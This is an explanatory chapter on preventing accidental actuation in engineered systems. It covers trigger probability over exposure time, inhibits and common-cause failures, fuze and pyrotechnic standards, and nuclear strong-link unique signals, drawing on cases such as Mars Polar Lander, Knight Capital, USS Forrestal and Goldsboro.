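An incidental trigger is more likely to occur during a longer exposure time. If such triggers arrive randomly at a constant average rate, a simple formula gives the size of this effect.

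Call the rate λ (lambda), in triggers per hour, and let T be the number of hours for which the system stays armed. Divide that time into n equal slices, each so short that it almost never contains two triggers. The chance of a trigger in one slice is λT/n, so the chance of none is 1 − λT/n. If the slices are independent, the chance that all n of them pass without a trigger is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter and n grows, this approaches exp(−λT). The probability P of at least one trigger, and so of a spurious actuation, is therefore

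P = 1 − exp(−λT)

Suppose an incidental trigger occurs once in 10,000 hours on average. If a system stays armed for a year, or 8,760 hours, the expected number of triggers, λT, is 0.876, and the probability of at least one, P, is about 58 per cent. If it is armed for one hour, P is about 0.01 per cent.

The product λT is the expected number of triggers. For short exposures it almost equals the probability of at least one trigger, but over a year it is noticeably higher. This is because some years would bring two or three triggers and others none, and the first trigger is enough to fire the system.

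Halving the exposure time lowers P exactly as much as halving the rate. This is useful because designers often can't control how frequently stray signals occur, but they can usually influence how long the system stays armed.

At the same trigger rate, the archive system would be armed for fourteen hours a night, or 5,110 hours a year, and P would be about 40 per cent. Shutting the valve each morning therefore reduces the yearly chance of a false discharge only from 58 to 40 per cent. The main benefit is that the remaining discharges happen at night, when the room is empty. However, the system will not respond to a daytime fire, and if fires were equally likely at every hour, it would miss ten in every twenty-four.

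If a system stores its trigger signals, the exposure time T must be counted from when it starts recording them. Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal could cut the engines only during the last 40 metres, but by then the software had been storing touchdown signals for about twelve minutes. A false signal at any point in that time would have the same effect as one during the last 40 metres.

### When the rate is not constant

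A constant rate is a reasonable assumption for stray events unrelated to what the system or its users are doing, but it would have been misleading in all three accidents.

If the gyroscope explanation is right, the Soyuz escape system had no chance of firing from the Earth's rotation during the first 26 minutes after the abort and was certain to fire a minute or so later. An average hourly rate would describe neither period. On Mars Polar Lander, the danger arose only when the legs opened, so arming the system for half as long would have helped only if the system was unarmed at that moment. Knight's servers had held the faulty Power Peg code for seven years without an incident, so an engineer estimating the rate from that record on the evening of 31 July would have put it close to zero.

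If the rate varies in a known way, the designer replaces λT in the formula with the sum of the rates over every hour in which the system is armed, or with an integral if the rate changes continuously. Suppose builders drill near the archive by day, so that an incidental trigger occurs once in 100 hours, but at night it occurs once in 100,000. Eight armed hours during the day then carry a risk of about 7.7 per cent, nearly 500 times the risk of about 0.016 per cent from sixteen armed hours at night. This pattern is probably realistic, since most accidents in Skaggs's survey happened during work on or near the system.

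The formula also describes one system at a time. It might give a fair estimate of how often a magnetic sea mine explodes by accident, averaged over decades. But treating a hundred mines as independent would badly underestimate the chance that a solar storm sets off twenty in half a minute.

Designers seldom know λ well. Suppose a team runs a system for 1,000 hours and sees no incidental trigger. If the true rate were three per 1,000 hours, the team would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. The trial therefore cannot confidently rule out a rate thirty times as high as the one per 10,000 hours used to calculate the 58 per cent figure for a year.

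### Clearing, disarming and removing

The one-line correction to the lander software made the engine command depend on fresh readings. Another system could get a similar result by clearing all stored triggers when it arms. This does little harm if the real event lasts. A lander on the ground stays there, so its sensors would soon give two more contact readings. But if a burglar breaks a window ten seconds before a shop's alarm arms itself, clearing the signal could make the alarm miss the burglary. The designer can instead keep the signal, record when it arrived, and set an age after which the system ignores it. An approval that somebody gave an AI agent last month may also need a time limit.

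Stored data can cause the same kind of trouble. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend exercise with test data, and on Monday one of its trading desks was still using that data to quote prices. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem, and noted that the firm had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

The engineer who pressed the touchdown button too early accidentally ran a good test for stored signals. In this test, a tester sends the trigger while the system is disarmed, removes it, then arms the system and checks whether it acts. In the archive, the tester would blow smoke at the detector with the lockout valve shut, let the air clear, and check the cylinder valves before anyone opens the lockout.

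Arming late avoids incidental triggers that come early. JPL concluded that the lander's software should not have read the touchdown sensors above 40 metres, because the false signals would have ended before the lander reached that height. Alternatively, the software could have read them earlier, to keep the processor load constant, and discarded the results. How late a system can arm depends on how well it can detect the right moment. The original plan was to start using the sensors at 12 metres, but the lander's radar did not work below about 40, which may be why the project changed the figure. Late arming can also leave the system unarmed when the real trigger comes. If the radar had never detected that the lander had reached 40 metres, the touchdown sensors could not have stopped the engines on the ground.

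An abort needs its own disarming procedure. Switching off the Soyuz launcher left the gyroscopes spinning without power while the escape system was still on, a combination the designers had apparently not planned for. After the accident, the engineers planned to switch off the escape system remotely after an abort and give it separate cables for arming and disarming. They also planned to block in-flight emergency commands until the rocket had confirmed liftoff, so that gyroscope drift on the pad could not set off the escape system.

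Disarming the escape system would be a harder decision with a crew on board. The crew may need it to get away from a fuelled rocket that has just failed to ignite properly, but the ground staff who help them out would have to work beneath it while it was armed. Blocking only the gyroscope trigger would remove one cause of a false escape and still let the launch team activate the system if the rocket caught fire.

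Old code is safest when nobody can start it, which usually means deleting it. Knight was trying to replace Power Peg with new code when the accident happened. Its mistake was to give the flag a new meaning before confirming that the old code was gone from every server. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and that a test in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter. With a new flag, the eighth server would probably still have mishandled the new programme's orders, but they would not have started Power Peg.

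Knight also had no clear rule for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, so its staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. Disconnecting it would have left customer orders unfilled, which is a failure on demand, but would almost certainly have cost less, because Knight was losing about $10 million a minute.

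## Inhibits and the problem of making them independent

Arming late and disarming promptly help only if the barriers that keep a system unarmed hold. The archive has one such barrier, the lockout valve. If its seal wears out, smoke from someone's lunch can trigger the system and flood the room with gas, even though the caretaker shut the valve that morning. The town could fit a second lockout valve further along the pipe, *in series* with the first, so that gas would reach the room only if both valves were open or leaking. The caretaker would then have to open two valves every evening.

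A system is *one-fault tolerant* against an accidental action if no single fault can cause it, and *two-fault tolerant* if no two faults can. One-fault tolerance therefore needs at least two inhibits, and two-fault tolerance needs at least three. These minimums may not be enough, because one fault can sometimes remove two inhibits. For example, if a single lever turned both of the archive's valves, one careless push would open both.

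### Three switches in a spacecraft

Spacecraft use small explosive charges for jobs such as separating stages and, on some rockets, destroying a vehicle that has gone out of control. NASA's 2023 bulletin *Including Key Design Features in Safety-Critical Pyrotechnic Firing Circuits* shows a firing circuit with three switches as inhibits. The *arm* switch connects the power supply to the circuit. The *high-side* switch is between the supply and the initiator, which sets off the charge, and the *low-side* switch is on the wire that carries the current back. Each switch has its own command. Current flows only around a complete loop, so if faults close two switches, the third still prevents the charge from firing.

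NASA recommends that crewed spacecraft have enough inhibits to prevent any two faults from accidentally firing a charge and killing the crew. Some recent crewed systems could tolerate only one such fault. Their designers gave accidental firing no special treatment, and the systems met their requirements, which were only for one-fault tolerance and a fail-safe design.

NASA objects to this because accidental firing can also take away the crew's means of escape. Suppose a rocket has a backup engine and carries destruct charges behind two inhibits. Both systems tolerate one fault. If the engine and its backup both fail, the mission is over, but an abort system can still carry the crew away. When one inhibit fails, nothing visible happens, but when the other fails, the charges explode, perhaps before the abort system can act. A third inhibit would keep the charges from firing after two failures,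 and NASA says it often needs little extra hardware.

If one of a circuit's three switches has welded shut and nobody can tell, the spacecraft launches with only two that work. NASA therefore wants a monitoring circuit on each inhibit, and notes that engineers traditionally do not count a switch as a safety-critical inhibit unless it has one.

The way designers use the arm switch can also remove an inhibit. In some recent programmes, the arm switch was part of the ground equipment, where it protected the ground crew. In others, software controlled the arming while the circuit stayed powered up to the last two switches. NASA wants the arm switch to close only when firing is imminent. This keeps all three inhibits in place for most of the flight. It also provides a warning, because an arm switch that closes at the wrong time shows that an accidental firing may follow.

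NASA also recommends putting the power supply and the arming system in separate *fault containment regions*, areas of the design that a fault should not be able to spread beyond. The high-side and low-side switches, along with the logic that commands them, need similar isolation from each other because one faulty chip could otherwise close both switches.

None of these switches stops energy that enters the wires beyond them, such as radio signals that can heat a bridgewire. For crewed systems, NASA asks that stray signals on the firing lines stay at least 16.5 decibels below the level at which the initiator might fire, or about 1/45 of the power. The control wires that lead to the firing circuit need a smaller margin of 6 decibels, or a factor of four in power.

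People can remove inhibits too. NASA's *HR-34*, a page of its software engineering handbook, covers a rule that a crewed space system must survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even when some other part has already failed. The handbook suggests that before a critical command takes effect, the software should ask the operator to confirm it and then check that the command is safe in the spacecraft's current state. The state check is probably more valuable, because an operator who has misunderstood the situation will tend to confirm the mistake.

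### Two locks and one missile launch

Weapons designers adopted a similar rule after many accidents. According to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), most fuzes of the First World War and earlier relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. In the Second World War, designers began to require that a fuze experience two independent *environments* (physical conditions such as acceleration or air pressure) before arming. *MIL-STD-1316*, the US military's safety standard for fuzes, still has that requirement.

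Fowler explains that a fuze must have at least two independent safety features, each removed by a different environment. At least one must depend on something that happens only after the munition starts to move. The other may depend on the launch command, provided that the command irreversibly commits the munition to launch. Designers should also avoid relying on any condition that the munition might meet earlier, for example in a lorry or a warehouse.

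A missile in a ship's launch tube has a safety and arming device, which contains a detonator with a small amount of sensitive explosive. A metal rotor holds the next explosive in the chain out of line, so that if the detonator goes off by accident, the blast stops at the rotor. Two locks prevent the rotor from turning.

When the crew commands a launch, an electrical signal opens one lock. If the motor then fails to ignite, the other lock still holds, so the misfired missile in the tube remains unarmed.

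If the motor ignites, the acceleration pushes a small weight back against a spring. The weight opens the remaining lock, and the same force starts to turn the rotor. Launch acceleration suits this job because almost nothing else that happens to the missile resembles it. It also supplies the energy as well as the signal, so there is no force to turn the rotor in storage.

A launch accelerates a missile for much longer than the impact of a fall does. If the motor accelerates the missile at 30 times gravity, after half a second the missile is moving at nearly 150 metres per second and has travelled about 37 metres. If somebody drops it one metre onto concrete, the acceleration may briefly be higher, but the missile's speed changes by less than 10 metres per second even if it bounces. A lock that needs a large total change in speed to open will therefore open during the launch but stay shut after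 the fall.

The rotor turns slowly enough that the missile leaves the *safe-separation envelope*, the space around the ship in which an explosion could hurt the crew, before the explosives line up and the missile is armed. When the missile reaches the target, a sensor sends current to the detonator, and the blast passes through the aligned explosives to the warhead.

The standard limits how often a fuze may go wrong at each stage. DEVCOM Armaments Center gives these figures for launched munitions:

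| Stage | Fuze arms | Fuze explodes |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

The limits on arming are looser after launch, probably because the launch has deliberately removed one or both locks. The phases also differ in length. A missile may spend twenty years in storage but only a fraction of a second in the tube.

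A failure rate as low as one in a million is hard to demonstrate. Fowler reports that the Navy has put more than 175,000 acceleration-armed devices of one family into service since 1957 without a single safety failure. If each device counts as one opportunity for failure, a true failure rate of one in 58,000 would still have about a 5% chance of producing no failures. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million devices without a failure.

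With two safety features, each needs to fail no more than once in 1,000 opportunities, a rate that about 3,000 successful trials can support. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million, but Fowler warns that this is valid only if the features are strictly independent.

*MIL-STD-1901A* applies similar rules to rocket motors. No single fault or common cause may arm the ignition system before a valid launch, and environmental forces should remove the safety features "wherever possible". But a motor that has not yet ignited cannot supply its own launch acceleration, so designers may have to use stored energy, such as a battery. The standard requires this energy to come from outside the ignition system unless that is impractical. Fowler explains that an internal source is dangerous because some missile batteries occasionally start by themselves. If battery power is also the signal to arm,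 that fault removes the safeguard against it.

The standard also forbids arming by hand unless operations require it and the reviewing authority approves. Even then, the crew must be able to disarm the system easily.

### Shared failures and the beta factor

A *common cause* is one event or flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. Fowler gives the example of two mechanical locks in the same housing, which can both fail if the housing does. Two circuits on one chip can both fail when the chip loses its connection to ground. The solar storm of 1972 was a common cause of failure in many mines. A crash can also be a common cause, because it can reproduce several steps of a genuine release, as the break-up of a bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina, did in 1961.

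Some common causes are hard to spot in a diagram. Fowler describes an electronic device that should arm only after two events, the intent to launch and the missile's first manoeuvre. A 15-volt signal represents one event and a 10-volt signal the other, so the diagram shows inputs from two different sources. But a stray 28 volts from the missile's power supply could reach both wires and look like both events. A steady voltage is therefore a poor signal, and some weapons instead require a pattern that accidents are very unlikely to produce.

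The *beta factor*, written β, is a simple way to include common causes in a calculation. It is the share of an inhibit's failures that come from a cause that defeats all the other inhibits too. Let Q be the probability that one inhibit fails. The part of Q that it shares with the others is βQ, and the part that is its own is (1 − β)Q. An accident happens if the shared cause occurs or if all n inhibits fail separately, so its probability P is approximately

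P ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Suppose each of three inhibits fails with probability 10⁻³. If the failures are independent, all three inhibits fail together with probability 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. If instead 5 per cent of each inhibit's failures come from a cause that disables all three, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The probability that all three fail separately is (0.95 × 10⁻³)³, which is negligible by comparison. The probability of an accident is therefore about one in 20,000, or 50,000 times the figure for independent inhibits.

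| Inhibits | If independent | If 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.09 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.00 × 10⁻⁵ |

A second inhibit makes the system about twenty times safer, but a third reduces the remaining risk by less than 2 per cent. Halving β from 5 to 2.5 per cent would roughly halve the risk, so a designer with two inhibits may reduce the risk more by separating them than by adding a third. If each inhibit has a failure probability of 10⁻³, even a system with three meets the fuze standard's one in a million only if the inhibits share no more than about one failure in 1,000.

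The 5 per cent is only an illustration. The true figure is hard to measure because systems built this carefully seldom have enough double failures to estimate it from. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every inhibit. A real one might defeat only two out of three, which would make a third inhibit worth more than the table suggests. Even so, an engineer should be suspicious of very small results. DEVCOM Armaments Center says that an analysis that depends on probabilities below 10⁻¹² "misses the point". The same caution applies to sensors that vote on whether to act, since they may share a flaw.

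### The fire on USS Forrestal

On 29 July 1967 the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal was off the coast of Vietnam, preparing to launch its second strike of the day. A parked F-4 Phantom carried unguided Zuni rockets, which ignited electrically. At about 10:50 a stray electrical signal ignited one rocket's motor, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*, a summary of the Navy's investigation. The rocket flew across the deck and hit the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk. The warhead's own safety mechanism kept it from exploding, but the fuel caught fire, and a 1,000-pound bomb fell from the Skyhawk into the flames.

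The bomb exploded 94 seconds after the fire began, and eight more large explosions followed within about five minutes. The fire and explosions killed 134 people, including 50 night crew who were asleep below the flight deck, and injured 161.

According to Stewart's *The Impact of the USS Forrestal's 1967 Fire on United States Navy Shipboard Damage Control* (2004), the investigating board read about 1,900 statements from 136 people. A camera that filmed launches had recorded the rocket leaving the Phantom. The board's report was about 7,500 pages long.

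The signal came when the pilot switched the aircraft from external power to its own. Naval Safety Command's *TDNH USS Forrestal Fire 29JUL67* calls it a power surge, and Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-6* describes "multiple electrical malfunctions" at that moment. The investigation did not blame a radar beam, although some later accounts do.

Two safeguards should have kept such a surge from reaching a rocket on a parked aircraft. One was a plug, the *pigtail*, that connected the rocket launcher to the aircraft's wiring. Navy rules allowed crews to connect it only when the aircraft was on the catapult, where a rocket that fired by accident would fly out to sea. The other was a safety pin that blocked the firing signal and was meant to stay in until just before take-off.

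Connecting the pigtail at the catapult sometimes delayed launches. A few weeks before the fire, the ship's weapons officers agreed that crews could connect it while aircraft were still parked, "leaving only safety pin removal at the cat". They recorded the decision in a memorandum of 8 July. The captain had to approve such changes, but nobody told him about this one.

The officers were relying on the pin, but the Phantom's was missing. The investigators thought the wind had probably caught the pin's tag and pulled it out, which sailors knew could happen. The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* reports that crews also removed pins early to save time. In a third version, from *In Compliance Magazine*, a weapons loader connected the pigtail and removed the pin before the engines started, and the pilot did not know.

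The memorandum supports the view that one group relaxed the pigtail safeguard because it was relying on the pin. If crews did pull pins early, they may have assumed that an unconnected pigtail made the pin unnecessary, which would have been true if everyone had followed the written rules. But there is no direct evidence of that reasoning, and it played no part if the wind removed the pin. Time pressure is a more likely common cause, since it explains the early connections and may also explain the early removals.

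The change raised the risk more than it seemed to. Suppose that under the original rules each safeguard was missing on one parked aircraft in 1,000. If the two were independent, both would be missing on one in a million. Once crews connect every pigtail early, a surge can reach the rockets on one aircraft in 1,000, even though the pins are missing no more often than before.

The board attributed the firing to three components that malfunctioned together: an electrical disconnect in the pylon under the wing, a safety switch on the rack, and a device in the launcher that should have diverted stray current. It found that the disconnect had a design defect and that crews could easily mistake a different missile launcher's pin, which would not have worked properly, for the correct safety pin. The investigation criticised the safety checks on the rocket but held nobody on board directly responsible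 and recommended no disciplinary action.

Later that year the Navy set up an independent board to review the explosive safety of its weapons. Fowler reports that if ordinary electronic switches replace a mechanical lock, the board requires two of them, because sticking closed is one of the two main ways such switches fail.

### Whether more inhibits always mean more safety

DEVCOM Armaments Center makes the case for more inhibits with coin tosses. Two people are less likely to both throw heads than one person is, so a designer who wants a safer system should require more things to go wrong together. The claim that more inhibits *always* mean more safety needs four premises:

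1. The action cannot happen by accident unless every inhibit fails.
2. Inhibits fail independently, so each new one multiplies the risk by a small number.
3. A new inhibit creates no new way for the action to happen.
4. People leave each inhibit in place until the action is due.

The bombs on the Forrestal are a counterexample to premise 1. Fire heated the explosive directly, so the number of locks on their fuzes made no difference. A defender of the premise can reply that this is a reason to use less sensitive explosives as well, not fewer locks. That seems right, but it implies that beyond some point money is better spent on something other than inhibits.

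Common causes undermine premise 2. In the earlier example, a third inhibit reduced the risk only from 5.09 to 5.00 in 100,000. A defender of the premise can reply that the risk still fell, and that the designer chose a poor third inhibit. If the third inhibit shared no causes of failure with the other two, it would fail in only 1 in 1,000 of the cases where they both failed. This would cut the risk a thousandfold, to about 5 in 100 million.

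This is the defenders' best reply, and it explains why fuze designers insist on a different environment for each lock. But it changes the advice from adding more inhibits to adding different kinds. The designer must also know that the new inhibit shares nothing with the others, and Fowler says total independence is impossible.

Complexity is the main objection to premise 3. Each inhibit adds wires, logic and procedures that can fail in new ways. For example, a monitoring circuit has to connect to the wires on either side of a switch, so a badly designed one could carry current around the switch it monitors. DEVCOM Armaments Center describes a safety check that backfired when certified components failed because somebody had marked "pass" on them. Fowler observes that engineers are more likely to overlook a common cause of failure as designs become more complex.

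A safety analysis can sometimes leave out the complicated parts of a system. DEVCOM Armaments Center recommends this for triggers under software control. The analyst assumes that the software will certainly fail, then checks whether a simple barrier, such as a mechanical lock, keeps the risk low enough by itself. If it does, nobody needs to estimate how often the software fails. This works as long as the software cannot also open the lock, which is harder to confirm in a system with more connections.

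More inhibits also mean more failures on demand. If each of three switches sticks open once in 1,000 attempts, the charge will fail to fire about three times in 1,000. If the charge releases a crew's parachute, failing to fire is also a safety problem. A designer could add a second firing circuit in parallel, but that circuit would need its own inhibits against accidental firing.

Premise 4 concerns the people who work with the system, and the Forrestal's crews had a strong reason to violate it. Every manual safeguard takes time, and somebody who skips one can see that others remain, so each safeguard seems to matter less as more are added. Fault tolerance does not account well for this, because NASA's rule about operators covers accidental actions, such as pressing the wrong button, while the decision about the pigtails was deliberate and applied to every launch.

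Defenders can reply that the Forrestal's safeguards were inconvenient and easy to remove, and that better ones would have stayed in place under pressure. No memorandum could have relaxed a lock that opens only after half a second of launch acceleration, because a sailor in a hurry cannot supply that acceleration. Monitoring would also help, because a cockpit light could have shown the pilot, before he switched power, that the pin was out.

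This reply largely succeeds where an environmental lock is possible. A second pin on the Phantom would probably have added little, because it would have had a similar tag in the same wind and the same crew waiting to remove it. A switch that only the catapult could close would have kept the circuit open on every parked aircraft, even with the pigtail connected and the pin missing. But many systems have no equivalent of launch acceleration. The archive's caretaker has to open the valves by hand, and if there were four on the pipe, he or she would probably start leaving some open all day.

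## Enabling signals that accidents are unlikely to produce

A bomb has no equivalent of the launch acceleration that opens a missile's lock. It falls the same way whether the crew dropped it or the aircraft broke up around it, so sensors that detect a fall cannot distinguish an attack from a crash. In an attack, however, someone decided to drop the bomb, and designers can make that decision detectable by having the crew send a signal that a crash is very unlikely to produce.

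### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. Three of the crew died, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes a 1987 review from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that describes what happened inside the bomb that came closest to a nuclear explosion.

| Step | Cause in an attack | Cause at Goldsboro |
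|---|---|---|
| A pin leaves the bomb's generator | The crew pulls a cord | The bomb bay twists |
| The generator supplies power | The falling bomb pulls out a cable | The same |
| Pressure switches operate, the parachute opens and a timer runs | The fall | The same |
| A switch in the bomb sends the firing signal | Impact with the ground | The same |
| The ready-safe switch moves to "armed" | The crew sends 28 volts from the cockpit | Did not happen |

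The pin had to move sideways to come out, so that a fall alone would not remove it. But when the aircraft broke up, the bomb bay distorted enough to pull the pin out, and the fall caused the other steps. Only the ready-safe switch stopped the firing signal.

The Air Force said at the time there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, disagreed in a secret 1969 memorandum, which became public in 2013. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb and found that three had not worked properly, according to Truthdig's *When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*. The fourth was "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", and Jones thought an electrical jolt could easily have shorted it.

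Wellerstein also quotes a Sandia film that gives both interpretations, that the bomb worked as designed and that every switch but one operated. Both can be true, and the disagreement is about how likely the last switch was to fail in such a crash. The film mentions more than 30 incidents in which a ready-safe switch operated inadvertently, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many switches were in service.

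The second bomb provides better evidence that a crash could move the ready-safe switch. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) summarises Sandia's analysis from a few weeks after the crash. The impact turned this bomb's switch to "armed". But the bomb was not close to a nuclear explosion, because its parachute did not open, its high-voltage battery never started, and the impact damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for a detonation.

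Jones's view seems stronger. Aircraft commonly use 28-volt power, so a damaged cable could have supplied the missing signal before the first bomb fell clear. But two bombs are too few to estimate how often that would happen.

### Strong links and weak links

Early nuclear weapon designers assumed that in an accident soldered joints would come apart, or that a short circuit to ground would keep the weapon from firing. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, says these assumptions had no technical basis and that later tests found cables and circuit boards behaved unpredictably. From the early 1970s, Sandia developed a design that does not depend on how these parts behave.

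The parts needed for a nuclear detonation sit inside an *exclusion region*, behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy capable of setting them off. The weapon must still work when the crew intends it to, so *strong links* control a path through the barrier. These tough switches block the energy and stay locked until they receive a *unique signal*, a pattern chosen so that accidents are very unlikely to produce it. The region also contains a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently before an accident becomes severe enough to defeat the barrier or the strong links.

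Donnell names three principles behind the design. *Isolation* means separating the weapon's critical parts from energy that could operate them, here with the barrier and strong links. *Incompatibility* means using energy or information that an accident will not duplicate, here the unique signal. *Inoperability* means that a part predictably stops working, as the weak link does.

Suppose an aircraft catches fire on the ground, as a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons did in Indiana in 1964. The cable insulation burns away, and live wires touch those leading to a strong link. The strong link receives bursts of current but not the right pattern, so it stays locked. As the weapon heats up, the weak link fails, perhaps because a material in it melts. If the fire later destroys the strong link, current can enter the exclusion region, but the weapon can no longer detonate.

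This works only if the weak link fails before the strong link. If a fire heated one end of the weapon and the weak link was at the other, the strong link might fail while the weapon still worked. Designers therefore place the two links close together. The weak link can also make a weapon that has been through a fire fail when someone later tries to use it.

Donnell gives the US requirement as no more than a one in a million chance of a nuclear detonation per accident that happens before anybody sends the enabling signals. The accident record cannot show whether a weapon meets this requirement. Donnell counts 32 accidents that burned or detonated a weapon's explosive or caused contamination, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. But if the chance had been 9 per cent per accident, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that 32 accidents would produce no nuclear detonation.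 Many of these accidents also involved older weapons without a unique signal. Donnell says destructive tests could not settle the question either, because possible accidents vary too much. The case for the design therefore rests mainly on the physics of its parts and the mathematics of the signal.

### The mathematics of 24 events

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes Sandia's signal as a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or type B. A might be a short electrical pulse and B a long one. The strong link compares each event with a pattern, typically cut into steel teeth, and unlocks only if all 24 match.

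If A and B were equally likely and each event was independent of the others, a random sequence would match a given pattern with probability

(1/2)²⁴ = 1/16,777,216

or about 1 in 17 million. This holds for every pattern, including 24 A's in a row. But a damaged weapon system does not toss coins. Its wiring, circuit boards and software all make some sequences likelier than others, and nobody can test every kind of damage to find out which.

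Spray and Cooper use the example of a pattern with 23 A's followed by one B. Suppose a damaged circuit produces A 23 times out of 24. The probability of a match is then

(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

or about 1 in 64, which is roughly 260,000 times the figure for random events.

Using twelve As and twelve Bs solves this. If p is the probability of an A, the pattern has probability p¹²(1 − p)¹², which is highest when p is one half. The worst case is therefore the original 1 in 17 million, and any bias towards A or B makes a match less likely. For example, if the circuit produces A nine times out of ten, the probability falls to about 1 in 3.5 trillion.

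Equal numbers are not enough, however. The sequence ABABAB and so on has twelve of each, but a loose live wire that swings between two contacts could produce it exactly. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that A follows A about as often as B does, and likewise after B. Spray and Cooper give this pattern as an example (the gaps only make it easier to read):

ABAA AABA ABAA BBBB ABBB BAAB

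It contains six AA pairs, six AB, five BA and six BB. Imagine the worst possible circuit of a particular kind, one in which each event depends only on the event before it. It would start with A and then produce each kind of pair in the same proportions as the pattern. Its probability of a match would be

(6/12)⁶ × (6/12)⁶ × (5/11)⁵ × (6/11)⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 8 million. No circuit of that kind can do better, whatever its bias.

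A circuit with a longer memory could produce the sequence ABBA repeated six times, which passes both tests but is still regular. Spray and Cooper add rules based on engineering experience. A pattern should have no more than four identical events in a row, should not be periodic or symmetrical, and should repeat as little of itself as possible. It should also share few long strings with other weapons' patterns. These rules reduce the threat from accidents that produce regular signals, but they do not give a proven upper limit on the risk.

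The length of 24 leaves room for mistakes. Each weapon has two independent safety subsystems for accidents, and each subsystem may fail no more than once in 1,000 to 10,000 accidents. Spray and Cooper allow for unrecognised weaknesses that make a match up to a thousand times more likely. That would raise the chance of a match from 1 in 17 million to about 1 in 17,000, which is still within the limit.

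### Locking after one wrong event

The calculations above also assume that the circuit gets only one attempt. If the strong link ignored wrong events and waited for the right one, a swinging wire that produced ABABAB would supply each needed event within two swings and open the link within 48. A single-try strong link instead locks at the first wrong event, which in half of all random sequences is the first event, and nobody can reset it remotely.

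Some weapons need a strong link that the crew can reset, for example to call off an attack. A fault that also sends the reset signal could then generate one pattern after another. Spray and Cooper assume that such a fault might last 30 days. At one random pattern per second, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of matching a 24-event pattern in that time. One resettable strong link, the MC2969, therefore uses 47 events, which would reduce the chance to about 1 in 54 million.

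Locking after one error makes failures on demand more likely. If each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving wrong, about one genuine signal in 400 would lock a 24-event strong link. Designers can reduce this risk by sending each event several times or by correcting errors, as long as the equipment handles each event separately.

### Keeping the pattern out of the machine

A long pattern gives little protection if a computer near the weapon stores it, because a fault need only make the computer send it. Spray and Cooper therefore want the equipment between the operator and the strong link to carry one event at a time and store none of the pattern. The operator keeps the pattern on a separate object, such as a plug-in memory key or a bar-coded card, and inserts that object only when the weapon is to be used.

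Crews cannot use the real signal for practice, since part of the system might record it and release it later. They instead use a training signal that deliberately breaks the rules, such as ABB repeated eight times.

Some aircraft have a keyboard on which the crew type eight characters, and a device expands these into all 47 events. Typing only eight characters is convenient, but it reduces the number of possible patterns from about 141 trillion to at most 4.3 billion. The device also stores information about the correct pattern, so a simple fault can produce a long run of correct events. Cooper warns in *Communication techniques for safely transmitting and verifying unique signals* that misusing unique signals can create "a false sense of complacency".

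Software has similar safeguards for payments, deletions and remote commands. With a *signed message*, the sender's software uses a secret key to calculate a signature from the message, and the receiver's software checks it with a matching public key. Random data will almost never pass the check. But if a program signs every order it receives, signatures have the same weakness as a stored pattern, because a wrong order created by a fault will also get a valid signature.

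A valid message can also arrive twice, perhaps because the network failed to confirm the first delivery. To prevent a second payment, the sender includes a *single-use number* and the receiver refuses any number it has already accepted. The signature has to cover the number, or somebody could attach a new number to an old message. A single-use approval for an AI agent can work the same way. The unique signal lacks this protection, because its pattern is the same every time and a recorded copy would work.

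A *typed confirmation* is closer to the unique signal. For example, before deleting a database, a program may ask the user to type its name. Six random letters would match a six-letter name about once in 309 million attempts, so an accidental match is less likely than with 24 random events. But people do not type at random. Someone who deletes test databases every day may type the name out of habit, and a script can fill it in with nobody present.

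### Accidents and forgeries

A signal can be hard to produce by accident but easy to forge. The unique signal is an example. Its pattern is usually unclassified, and anyone who knew it and could reach the wires could send it. Keeping the pattern secret would not make accidents less likely, because a short circuit is no more likely to produce a published pattern than a secret one. Spray and Cooper make the same point about encryption. They describe their safeguards for the operator's controls as protection against a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

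A signal that is hard to forge can still be easy to send by accident. A car's remote key sends a coded message that a thief would struggle to forge, but other keys in the owner's pocket can press the button and unlock the car.

| Signal | Hard to produce by accident? | Hard to forge? |
|---|---|---|
| Unique signal | Yes, if no equipment stores it | No |
| Typed database name | Yes, unless habit or a script supplies it | No |
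| Car's remote key | No | Mostly |
| Message that a program signs automatically | No, if a fault can start the program | Yes, while the key stays secret |
| Message that a person signs with a separate device | Yes, if signing takes deliberate steps | Yes, while the key stays secret |

A designer who needs both properties has to test for each separately. Sending random data to the car's lock would suggest that it was very secure, but would not reveal the problem with the pocket.

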